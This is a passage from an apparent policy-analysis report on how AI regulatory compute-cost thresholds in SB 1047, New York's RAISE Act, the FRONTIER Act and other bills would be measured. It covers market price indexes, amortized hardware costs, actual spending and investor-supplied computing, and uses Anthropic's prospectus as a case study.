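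CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set October 5 as the first trading day for futures on Silicon Data's indexes for the H100 and the newer B200. Each contract would cover 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month, and settle in cash. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, extended its review in September. CME agreed on November 4 to another 60 days, so trading could begin in early 2027 at the soonest, according to the Chinese financial news report *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (金融界, 2026). ICE announced futures on Ornn's index in May and on an index from the company NATIVX in July, according to Bulusu's *ICE to launch futures on NATIVX compute price index* (2026).

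*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product while CME faced a long review. *January 2027* (FutureSearch, 2026) analyzes a market that pays out based on the monthly average of Ornn's index for the H200, another NVIDIA chip. People can therefore already bet on one of these indexes, but that is no evidence that the index is sound enough to use in a statute.

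The CFTC's doubts about computing prices are close to those a court would have. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the preliminary view that prices form mainly in opaque private deals and vary dramatically by provider, region and contract. Under the agency's guidance, a settlement price should be reliable, publicly available and timely, and should come from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate. The agency asked the public whether any price series for computing meets that standard. It also raised the problem that some indexes use rates that sellers set themselves.

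Manipulation is a greater risk when a law also depends on the index. If a developer used 35 million chip-hours and the index was at $2.86, its training cost would be just above $100 million, and a fall of two cents would take it below. In comments to the CFTC, Andrawes Bahou of the startup Compute Desk warned that indexes of on-demand and short-term prices cost little to move, because few trades feed into them. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, said that related companies could trade with each other to create a false impression of demand. Futures regulation would help by requiring exchanges to watch for such conduct. But the trading firms DRW and Jump, which back Silicon Data, also plan to trade on its index.

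According to AI CERTs, Silicon Data restated its past index values in December 2025 when it changed its method. If a law relied on the index, a restatement could move a developer across the threshold after training had begun. A bill could prevent this by using the index values as first published, and it could use a monthly average to reduce the effect of price spikes. Ornn's futures already settle on an average of daily values, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts*. The bill would also need to name a substitute in case the publisher closed the index or changed what it measures.

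No current bill names an index, so an index can only be evidence of the price. Under SB 1047, a developer could reasonably have cited one and explained why it fitted the purchase. Under RAISE, the developer would have to show that the index averages published American prices. CF Benchmarks' draft comes closest to meeting the publication condition, but its panel includes Scaleway, a French company, and its rules do not limit the listings to the United States. An index of private contracts does not clearly meet either condition.

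### A price for thousands of chips over months

The 16-bit run would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. On-demand prices are for a different kind of purchase. SemiAnalysis reports that most of the rental market is contracts for at least six months. In early 2026 its staff struggled to find even 64 H100s or H200s for rent, and half the providers they asked had none left. Its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February through April, and a posted price is hardly a market price if nobody can rent at it.

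The contract price for a large block of chips is the best available figure for both SB 1047's "average market prices" and "prevailing" prices. At SemiAnalysis's April range of $2.10 to $2.70, the 16-bit run exceeds the threshold and the 8-bit run does not. Using the contract price also fits the bills' aim of sparing smaller companies, because it avoids calculating a developer's cost for millions of hours at the highest retail rate.

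RAISE requires published prices, which suggests using the price of reserved capacity. Google, AWS and Lambda all publish such prices, ranging from $5.20 to $6.16. The average is $5.67, using the midpoint of Lambda's range. At that price, the 16-bit run would cost $397 million and the 8-bit run $199 million. Requiring published prices therefore more than doubles the calculated cost and brings the 8-bit run under the law.

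The contract price has real weaknesses:

- Outsiders can't verify it. The individual answers are confidential, and the firm that collects them also arranges deals.
- It assumes a longer commitment than the run needs. A developer that signs for a year to train for three months has bought four times as many hours as it counts, and SemiAnalysis's figures also assume that the customer prepays about 25%.
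- The largest AI companies mostly sign for four or five years. The one-year price reflects the demand of other customers more than theirs.
- It can be out of date. If contract prices had risen after April by the 15% that AWS added to its reservation price between August and October, the middle of the range would be $2.76, and the 8-bit run would cost $97 million.

A developer whose result is as close to the threshold as $97 million should not rely on it, because the survey's own range is much wider than the 3% gap. The published reservation prices are easier to check, but they err in the other direction. They are too high because they are list prices for far smaller purchases, and a buyer of 30,000 chips would negotiate a lower price.

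### Chips without a comparable price

A market price for the H100 is easy to find because many companies rent it out. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips also have list prices, but nearly all the offers come from the company that designed the chip, so an average mostly reflects that company's own prices. If the same company trained the AI model, it can change its calculated training cost by changing its list prices, which makes the average poor evidence of a market price.

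Some companies design chips only for their own data centers, so those chips have no rental price. The bills still provide a starting point because they price computing at general "cloud compute" rates, not at the rate for a particular chip. The Illinois amendments come closest to providing a method, by referring to the "average cost of an equivalent amount" of computing. The developer can convert its chip-hours to the hours a commonly rented chip would have needed for the same work.

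Suppose a developer uses 60 million hours on an in-house chip with a peak speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at 50% utilization. There are two ways to convert this to H100 hours:

- By peak speed, the chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the run equals 30 million H100 hours. At $3 an hour, it costs $91 million.
- By operations performed, the run amounts to 1.08 × 10^26, which an H100 at 40% utilization would complete in 38 million hours. At $3 an hour, it costs $114 million.

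The second method is better because it measures the work the chips actually did, but it requires an assumption about how well the H100 would have performed. A developer could lower its calculated cost by assuming an unusually efficient H100 run. The developer should therefore use the same assumption for every model, ideally one based on its own experience with H100s.

Conversion also gives developers a reason to choose a chip that costs less per operation. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than twice the H100's speed, so the 16-bit run would take about 31 million hours on B200s at the same utilization. SemiAnalysis's composite prices in the spring of 2026 were $3.68 per hour for the B200 and $2.82 for the H100. At those prices, the same operations cost $114 million on B200s and $197 million on H100s. A developer that trained on H100s should use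 the H100 price, since there is a market for that chip. If there is no market for the chip a developer used, the fairest substitute is one of the same generation and similar speed.

RAISE and Michigan's bill both require American prices, which is a further problem for chips that nobody rents out in the United States, such as the H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3. The H800 has slower connections than the H100, so the American price of an H100 is an upper limit on what an H800 would rent for. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2, the middle of the $1.90 to $2.10 range that SemiAnalysis records for one-year H100 contracts in late 2024. Discounting the $2 by a little over 10% for the slower connections would take V3 below Michigan's $5 million test.

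## Owned and discounted hardware: market price or actual spending

The largest developers rarely pay the market price for computing, because they usually own their chips or rent them on private terms. A rule based on market prices therefore doesn't reflect what they spent, while a rule based on actual spending depends on the developer's own accounting records.

Suppose two developers each use 40 million chip-hours when the market price is $3 per chip-hour. The first pays that price, and the second has negotiated a price of $2. Under a market-price rule, each has a training cost of $120 million. Under an actual-spending rule, the second developer's cost falls to $80 million, so a $100 million threshold covers only the first.

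### What an hour on an owned chip costs

A developer that owns its chips has no invoice for a training run. The chips will outlast the run, so someone has to decide how much of their purchase price belongs to it. That share is the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Purchase price. They start with the price of a server divided by the number of chips in it. If they know only the price of a bare chip, they multiply it by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, which is the average ratio for three generations of NVIDIA chips.
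2. Networking. They multiply the result by 1.23, because the network between servers makes up about 19% of the cost of a whole cluster.
3. Depreciation. They assume that chips lose value as newer ones offer more computing per dollar. A chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The run bears the value that the chips lose while it uses them.
4. Energy. They multiply the rated power of the hardware by the share it really draws (75% for NVIDIA chips), by an overhead for cooling and power distribution (1.1 for the largest cloud companies, 1.25 for others), by the price of electricity and by the chip-hours.

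The third step uses two formulas:

value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since purchase)

hardware cost of run = value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The purchase cost here includes networking. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chips lose value. The second formula assumes this loss is linear, which overstates the cost of a three-month run by about 4%.

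Suppose a developer pays $35,000 per H100, installed in servers, and starts training a year later. Networking raises the cost to about $43,000 per chip, and a year of depreciation lowers it to about $31,000. The hardware then costs $1.15 per chip-hour. If each chip and its share of the server are rated at 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds about 10 cents at the higher overhead, for a total of $1.25. A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations takes 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, so it costs $87 million.

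That result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the same developer had started training as soon as it had the chips, the run would have cost $118 million. Company accounts usually spread a purchase evenly over the equipment's expected life, and the number of years assumed matters just as much. The run costs $122 million if the $43,000 is spread over three years and $64 million if it is spread over six.

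Whether to count idle time is another choice. The formula charges the run only for the hours it used, although the developer also paid for the hours when the chips were idle. If the chips are idle a fifth of the time and the developer spreads that cost over the hours they work, the $87 million becomes $107 million. Cottier and colleagues' method also leaves out the data center building, its staff, maintenance and interest on loans, so it understates an owner's full cost. A cloud company has to recover all of these expenses in its rental price.

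The method is weakest for chips that nobody sells, such as Google's TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable NVIDIA chip sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. Google's books would replace the manufacturing estimate with the actual figure, but someone would still have to decide how much of the design cost to assign to each chip.

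### How the estimates compared

For frontier models released up to 2023, the cloud-price estimates were about twice the amortized ones on average. The gap would have been wider with on-demand prices, but Cottier and colleagues normally used the rate for a three-year commitment because quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below list price.

Estimated costs grew at almost the same rate under both methods, 2.5 times a year with cloud prices and 2.4 times with amortized costs. The choice of method therefore hardly affects a study of trends, but a twofold difference in cost can easily determine whether a model exceeds a threshold.

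Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against developers' own figures for only two models.

| Model | Amortized estimate | Cloud-price estimate | Cost from developers' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8–0.9M | $2.0M | About $1.2M |
| OPT-175B | $0.7M | $1.5M | $2.0M |

The OPT-175B figure comes from Meta's training logbook, which gives a rate of $2,500 an hour for a run of 793.5 hours. The BLOOM figure is less direct, assigning 37% of a €3 million grant to the final run because that run used 37% of the project's energy. The amortized estimate was closer for BLOOM and the cloud-price estimate for OPT-175B, so neither method reliably reproduced what developers reported. For models trained on NVIDIA chips, the 90% range around an amortized estimate runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure. Most of that uncertainty comes from guessing chip prices and chip-hours, so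 a developer working from its own records would produce a much more accurate estimate.

A regulator could not apply the factor of two as a constant today. For Grok 4, a later model, Epoch AI got the same result by both methods. Some large renters now pay more than the posted short-term price. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 NVIDIA chips. That is about $11.20 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price for those chips. Dwarkesh attributes the difference to developers' need for computing at large scale and with strong security, which spot rentals do not provide. If such a developer used a spot index, a market-price rule would count only about half of what it paid.

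### Which words govern in New York's definition?

Print B, the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), combines language from both rules. It defines compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute" in the final training run "when calculated using" average published market prices. The first phrase suggests actual spending, which would be $87 million for the owner in the example above. The second requires market prices, which would give $397 million at $5.67 per chip-hour, the average published price for reserved capacity.

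The better reading is that market prices determine the amount. If the developer's payments determined it, the references to published prices, the United States and the start of training would have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings with that result. Under the market-price reading, the words "incurred to pay" can still limit the calculation to computing for which the developer incurred some cost, which could matter when an investor supplies computing free of charge. A developer with a 60% discount has still incurred a cost, so its computing counts at the full market price.

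An owner might also argue that it paid for chips and electricity rather than "for compute", and so incurred no relevant cost. This argument would exempt every developer with its own data center, including some of the largest. Nothing in print B suggests that the legislature meant to regulate only developers that rent. The developer's right to make a reasonable assessment doesn't help the owner either, because it gives some freedom in estimating the market price but doesn't allow the developer to use a different price.

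The definition of a large developer is harder to read this way. It applies to a person that "has spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on frontier models. In ordinary English, the owner in the example has spent $87 million. But the definition counts spending in "compute costs", which print B has already defined by market prices. It would be odd for the term to change meaning a few lines later, so the owner has probably "spent" $397 million under the act.

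The developer can reasonably respond that the drafters could have written that a developer's compute costs exceed $100 million, without using the word "spent". Courts also often read ambiguous laws narrowly when they carry penalties. Even so, winning might only delay the duties, because the developer would have paid $174 million after training a second model at the same cost.

The market-price reading benefits a developer that overpays. If a developer pays $120 million for computing worth $95 million at published prices, only the $95 million counts, and the model does not count as a frontier model.

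### What the FRONTIER Act counts as spending

The federal bill avoids this conflict by leaving out market prices. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "AI-related development expenditures" as "amounts paid or incurred" attributable to developing AI or to related work such as security and evaluation. A developer that negotiates a 50% discount on computing therefore reports half as much spending on it.

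"Paid or incurred" is a phrase from tax law. A company incurs an amount when it becomes liable for it, which may be before or after it pays. The FRONTIER Act does not specify which date counts when the two differ. The difference hardly matters for a monthly electricity bill, but a large prepayment for computing could move a developer into a higher tier well before it receives the service.

The amounts count "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". A developer that expenses a cost subtracts all of it from the current year's profit, while one that capitalizes it records an asset and subtracts the cost gradually. Without this clause, two developers who paid the same amounts could fall into different tiers because their accountants treated the payments differently.

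The salaries of the people who develop, secure and test models would normally count too. Payment in shares is less certain, because a company that pays an engineer in stock records an expense but spends no cash. The amounts can be large. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff account for 29–49% of full development costs when equity is included and 19–33% when it is not.

The bill adds affiliates' spending to the developer's own, but all three parts of its definition of an affiliate require control "through an intermediary" or "through such intermediary". American securities rules usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, the bill would count the spending of a company two levels up the corporate chain but not that of the immediate parent. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a developer could exploit it until Congress corrected the text.

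A 36-month total also depends more on recent spending for a fast-growing company than for a stable one. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that growth rate, most of the total comes from the last year.

Developers would have few official answers to questions about the definition. The FRONTIER Act authorizes regulations on subjects including safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations and the size of the thresholds, but not on how to calculate expenditures. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The Under Secretary of Commerce could publish informal guidance, but a court would not have to follow it.

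### Does buying a data center count at once?

Once the developer has paid for a data center's building and chips, the whole payment probably counts as an amount paid. Accountants capitalize a data center because it will last for years, but the bill disregards that treatment, so none of the payment is left to spread over later years.

The purchase price of hardware can be much higher than its amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortized hardware and energy cost of the final run was $40 million. If a developer bought that hardware solely for AI development, the FRONTIER Act would count the $800 million.

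A purchase that counts in full when it is made also drops out of the 36-month total all at once. Suppose a developer buys $1.2 billion of chips for training and spends another $100 million a year on development. Its 36-month total exceeds $1 billion immediately and reaches as much as $1.5 billion. Three years after the purchase, the total drops to $300 million, even if the developer is still training on the same chips. If the bill spread the purchase evenly over six years, the total would never exceed $900 million and the developer would never meet the spending condition.

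The developer's best counterargument rests on the word "attributable". A data center may train models this year and serve customers next year, and the bill's list of activities does not include serving customers. At the time of purchase, nobody knows how the developer will divide the chips' time between the two over their life. The developer could count the share it plans to use for development, or wait and count the actual use each month. Waiting would amount to amortizing the purchase, and the bill requires developers to disregard amortization. A documented estimate at the time of payment fits the text better, though the developer would have a reason to make it low.

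Signing a contract for computing should not be enough to make the contract amount count as a training cost. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion. Most of that money is for computing that suppliers have yet to deliver. A company normally incurs the cost of a service as the supplier provides it, so the bill would count these amounts over many years.

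Leases fall between buying and renting. A developer that leases chips for a total of $1.5 billion over five years pays $900 million in any 36 months, which is below the threshold. If it bought the same chips for $1.5 billion, it would exceed the threshold on the day it paid. The state could argue that a developer incurs the entire rent when a non-cancellable lease begins, especially since accounting rules require it to record the obligation on its balance sheet at that point. The more natural reading is that the developer incurs the rent month by month. Under that reading, a company near the threshold could easily stay below it by leasing.

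The timing matters because the bill tests developers on the first day of each month. If a frontier developer with enough revenue made a $1 billion payment on March 20, it would become a large frontier developer on April 1. Once the bill had been law for a year, that developer would have until June 30 to publish its safety framework and hire an auditor.

### One pool of computing: Anthropic's prospectus

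An actual-spending rule works only if a developer's books separate the activities that count from those that do not. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public describes a frontier developer's spending in unusual detail but does not separate these activities. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. The latest amendment is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17.

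The October prospectus describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not disclose how Anthropic decides the split between training, research and serving. Anthropic reports computing costs under all three of its main headings: cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. The last two rows of the table are Tom's Hardware's estimates, and the other figures come from the prospectus.

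| Computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The $5.93 billion in the last row is the closest available figure for AI development, but it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Some of that use is arguably part of development, such as an engineer writing training software, but some isn't, such as a company lawyer reviewing a lease. The figure also covers every model and experiment, so nobody could use it to calculate the cost of a single training run.

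For Anthropic, the missing split would not change the result under the FRONTIER Act. The Wall Street Journal, in an article quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, put the company's 2025 spending on computing at $7.3 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The total is $26.1 billion over 21 months, and Anthropic would reach the top tier's $10 billion threshold if development accounted for about 38% of it. Tom's Hardware's estimates put the share for training, research and internal use at 66% or more in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue is also far above the $5 billion condition.

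For a smaller company, the share of computing spending assigned to development would determine whether it meets the $1 billion condition. If a developer spent $1.6 billion on computing over 36 months and nothing else counted, it would meet the condition with 70% assigned to development but not with 50%.

Even if a developer divides the chip-hours correctly, the training cost is still undetermined, because hours in the same pool have different prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its computing costs for the quarter. The amended prospectus describes this computing as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under the company's multi-year contracts. A developer must therefore decide whether training used the cheaper hours, the more expensive ones or some of each.

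Suppose a developer has 100 million chip-hours at $2 each under a long contract and rents another 50 million at $4 each. One training run uses 40 million. The run costs $80 million if the developer assigns it the long-contract hours, $160 million if it assigns it the short-term hours, and $107 million at the average price of all 150 million hours. The developer could defend the $80 million figure because it planned the run in advance and rented the extra chips to meet customer demand. It could defend the $107 million figure because the chips were interchangeable. A legislature that used actual spending for a single model would have to choose a method, and the average price is the hardest to manipulate.

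Unused capacity creates a similar problem. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon regardless of use. Under a market-price rule, an unused chip-hour adds nothing to the training cost because no training took place. Under an actual-spending rule, the developer has paid for the hour and must decide whether to assign the expense to development, to customers or to neither.

Anthropic's hardware pool is also becoming more varied. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes an initiative called Anthropic Direct, in which the company obtains its own chips and installs them in rented data centers. Anthropic's agreements with Broadcom are five-year equipment leases with about $161.2 billion in rent. Calculating what Anthropic spent on one model could therefore involve cloud invoices, lease payments and depreciation on purchased hardware.

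### The case for each rule

The main advantage of a market-price rule is that it makes costs comparable across developers. Two developers that use the same chips for the same number of hours have the same compute cost, whether they own, lease or rent them. Neither can lower the figure by changing its depreciation schedule or moving a purchase to another year.

A market-price rule also protects business secrets. If a developer disclosed both its chip-hours and its actual spending, anyone could divide the spending by the chip-hours to learn its contract price, which would be useful to competitors and suppliers. With a market price, the developer can disclose its chip-hours and let outsiders check the arithmetic without seeing a contract.

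The first argument for using actual spending is that it can be audited. An accountant can trace the total to invoices, bank payments and ledgers that the company already keeps for tax and for its investors. Nobody has to choose among prices for the same chip that range from under $1.40 to over $12. The share spent on training is harder to audit than the total because it depends on the company's own allocation method. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act examines compliance with a safety framework, not the developer's spending.

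Actual spending also reflects a company's resources more realistically. A startup that trains on chips it bought cheaply may look wealthy under a market-price rule, even though it never had $100 million. Counting only what it spent fits the aim of sparing small companies.

But an actual-spending rule can have the opposite effect when applied to a single model. The table compares three developers, using the owner's $1.25 from above, $2.40 for a one-year contract and an assumed $4 for chips at short notice.

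| Developer | Price per chip-hour | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $1.25 | $87M | $44M |
| Renter with a one-year contract | $2.40 | $168M | $84M |
| Renter at short notice | $4.00 | $280M | $140M |

At a market price of $2.40, all three developers would exceed the $100 million threshold with the 16-bit run, and none would with the 8-bit run. Under actual spending, the owner would stay below the threshold with either run, while the short-notice renter would exceed it with either. The owner is likely to be the larger company, since it could afford to buy tens of thousands of chips in advance. A market price is therefore the better basis for a threshold on a single model, even though the price is hard to choose.

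Actual spending works better than market price for a company's total, as in the FRONTIER Act. A startup that overpays for one training run is still far below $1 billion, and a company that buys its chips cheaply has to count the whole purchase.

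## Computing supplied by investors and affiliates

A cost rule is easiest to apply when a developer pays cash for computing from a company it has no other connection to. Many developers get some of their computing from an investor, a parent company or a public body, and pay in shares or not at all. A cloud company can invest by granting credits that the developer exchanges for chip-hours. It can also invest cash that the developer has agreed to spend at its data centers, or offer a special discount. A parent can let a subsidiary use its chips without billing it, and a government can give researchers time on a supercomputer.

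### Investors that are also suppliers

The fullest official account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency used its legal power to demand records from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Its staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". According to press reports that the staff cite, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the spending commitment, but internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

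Developers could use the committed money for training, serving customers or storing data, so the size of a commitment is weak evidence of training cost. The staff also found that some partner discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. That comparison is loose because the advertised discounts they cite range from 6% on Amazon's cloud to about 56% on Google's, and they did not study what other large customers had negotiated.

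Anthropic's 2026 prospectus shows the same pattern with much larger sums. The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* and, for the chip maker AMD, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The entry for Microsoft's investment comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That article also reports that six suppliers and partners bought $26 billion of shares when Anthropic went public in November.

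| Company | What it invests or lends | What Anthropic buys or leases from it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion so far, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of computing through 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion so far, up to $20 billion more | At least $114.5 billion of computing through 2033 |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans | A five-year chip lease for $125.2 billion |
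| AMD | Up to $5 billion in shares | Over $20 billion of computing |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion share purchase | At least $44.9 billion of computing |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* puts Amazon's investment to date lower, at $13 billion. It also reports that Amazon will release the further $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity.

The Broadcom loan is the most unusual of these arrangements, because Anthropic never receives the money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that lets Anthropic give Broadcom a note (a promise to pay later) instead of cash when a quarter's rent on the chips falls due. The note normally carries 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. Reuters reports that the notes can convert into Anthropic shares and could cover about a third of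 the lease. Anthropic could therefore train a model on these chips and eventually pay for part of the computing in shares.

None of the bills excludes computing that an investor funded. A developer would have a weak case for excluding money that comes from an investor and returns to it as payment for computing, because the developer gave up shares to get that money. Such an exclusion would also be impossible to administer, because customers' payments and investors' money go into the same accounts and nobody can tell which dollars paid for a training run. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the prospectus.

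### Free computing under a market-price rule

Suppose a startup trains a model with 40 million H100 chip-hours when the market price is $3 per chip-hour. The run performs slightly more than 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, and it costs $120 million at market prices.

SB 1047 applies a market price to the quantity of computing used, however the startup got it, so the free hours count in full and the startup has a covered model. The Michigan bill and the Illinois amendments also put a price on a quantity of computing.

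New York's print B is less clear because it uses the words "cost incurred to pay for compute". If an investor supplied the computing hours for free, the startup can argue that it incurred no such cost.

There are two good objections to the startup's reading. First, the definition does not specify who has to incur the cost, and the investor incurred one when it bought the chips and the electricity. Second, the reading produces an absurd jump in cost. Print B prices discounted computing at the full market rate, so a startup that paid one dollar for the hours would have a compute cost of $120 million, while a startup that paid nothing would have none.

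The startup has a better argument at the next step, because the definition of a large developer does specify who has to spend the money. It covers only a person that "has spent" over $100 million. A company that owns its chips has at least spent something, so it is reasonable to measure its spending at market prices, but a company that received its computing as a gift has spent nothing in any ordinary sense. On that reading, the startup could have a frontier model without being a large developer, and nobody would have to write a safety protocol for the model.

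However, pure gifts of this size are probably rare. FTC staff found that the cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue from their partners, and in several cases access to core technology. A startup that gives up shares for credits has paid for its computing without spending cash, so the computing hours should count at the full market price.

Computing supplied by a government comes closest to a gift, since governments usually take no shares in return. The language model BLOOM used a French public supercomputer, but its computing was worth only about $2 million at cloud prices, and no academic project has come near $100 million. Print B also exempts universities for academic research, and its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organizations. A company that received a very large grant of public computing would not qualify for either exemption, but it would have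 the strongest claim to have spent nothing.

Casper and colleagues' exception for open resources would not cover donated chip-hours. A cloud company knows exactly how many hours it gave away. Unlike an open model, which anyone can download, a grant of computing gives one developer an advantage over its competitors.

### What counts as "paid or incurred"

Under the federal FRONTIER Act's spending test, a true gift of computing adds nothing to the recipient's total. It is harder to determine how to count computing received in exchange for something else.

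Broadcom's notes are the easier case. Anthropic becomes liable for the rent when it falls due, so the rent counts even if Anthropic pays it with a note. The rent should not count again when Anthropic later repays the note or converts it into shares. The interest on the note probably should not count either, because it is a cost of borrowing, not of AI development. If Anthropic had paid the rent with a bank loan, few people would call the bank's interest a development expenditure.

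The same reasoning excludes a much larger item, the loss a developer records when its convertible notes and similar instruments become more valuable to the investors holding them. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic recorded a $72.4 billion loss for this reason in the first half of 2026. The notes gained value mainly because Anthropic did. If such losses counted as development spending, a developer could move into a higher tier simply because investors had become more optimistic about it.

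If a developer issues shares in exchange for computing credits, the better reading is that the shares count as an "amount paid", at some dollar value. Companies regularly pay suppliers in shares, and tax law treats this as payment. A developer could still argue that the phrase means only money.

It is less clear when computing credits count. Suppose a startup issues shares in 2027 for credits that it uses gradually until 2030. The startup paid in 2027, which suggests counting the full value then. But it does not yet know how much of the computing will go to development, as with a newly bought data center. Counting credits as the startup redeems them would be more accurate, though it fits the word "paid" less well.

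The table applies the rules to the startup's 40 million chip-hours.

| How the startup got the hours | SB 1047 | RAISE print B | Added to the FRONTIER Act total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid the market price with an investor's cash | $120M | $120M | $120M |
| Paid half price as an investor's partner | $120M | $120M | $60M |
| Gave notes for rent at the market price | $120M | $120M | $120M |
| Exchanged shares for credits | $120M | $120M | Value of the shares or of the computing |
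| Used a parent company's chips without charge | $120M | Probably $120M | What the parent paid, if it is an affiliate |
| Received a gift | $120M | $120M, but possibly no duties | Nothing |

### Putting a value on payments in shares

No bill explains how to value shares that a developer gives in exchange for computing, but American accounting and tax rules offer several possible methods. A company that pays a supplier in shares normally records the expense at the shares' value on the date of the deal. Before the accounting rules changed in 2018, companies used the value of either the shares or the service, whichever they could measure more reliably. For tax purposes, a supplier that receives shares for a service generally reports their market value as income, and the buyer deducts the same amount.

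The choice of valuation method can matter a great deal for a fast-growing company. Suppose the startup issued shares worth $90 million for its 40 million chip-hours, and the shares had tripled in value by the end of training. The training cost is $90 million if measured by the shares' value on the date of the deal, $120 million if measured by the value of the computing, and $270 million if measured by the shares' value at the end of training. The last figure is plainly wrong as a training cost because most of it is the investor's profit. Of the other two, the value of the computing is better for a threshold, because many companies sell chip-hours, whereas a private company's share price depends on occasional funding rounds with complicated terms.

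A drafter should not simply count computing credits at face value. If a developer can spend $120 million of credits only at the average list price of $7.36 per chip-hour, it gets about 16 million chip-hours. A large buyer with a one-year contract at $2.40 per chip-hour would pay $39 million for the same hours.

Prices between related companies need a different rule. American tax law uses the arm's-length standard, which requires companies with common owners to charge each other what unrelated companies would. For some routine services, they may charge each other at cost. Either method could work for computing from a parent company's data center, and choosing between them is much like choosing between market price and actual spending.

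When a subsidiary publishes its own accounts as part of selling shares to the public, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission expect those accounts to include costs that the parent paid on its behalf. Similarly, when a major shareholder pays a company's expenses, they expect the company to record the expenses as its own and treat the payment as a further investment by the shareholder. A legislature could adopt this rule in one sentence, and it would close most of the gap that free computing creates in an actual-spending rule.

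The arm's-length standard would also cover discounts that are really payments in shares. Suppose a cloud company that invests in a startup normally charges $3 per chip-hour, but charges the startup $1.50 and takes extra shares for the difference. For 40 million chip-hours, the startup's invoices total $60 million, but it has also paid perhaps another $60 million in shares. An ordinary volume discount is different, because the seller gets nothing extra for it. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to compare the startup's price with what the cloud company charges customers of similar size in which it has no stake.

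Circular deals can also overstate the cost of computing. A cloud company might invest $120 million in a startup and sell it $80 million worth of computing for $120 million. The cloud company reports higher sales and has in effect paid $80 million for its shares in the startup. An actual-spending rule would count $120 million unless someone corrected the price. Casper and colleagues would allow developers to use market values when they lack precise figures, as companies do with "fair value" in their accounts, but would require an itemized report that documents each estimate. But every correction to an actual-spending rule brings back the problem of finding a market price.

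### Who counts as the developer

When two companies contribute to one model, their status as large developers can depend on whether the law treats them as one developer. Suppose a startup buys $70 million of computing for a training run, and a cloud company adds free hours worth $50 million. The model costs $120 million at market prices, but the startup has spent only $70 million and the cloud company at most $50 million. Neither is a large developer under New York's print B unless they count as a single person.

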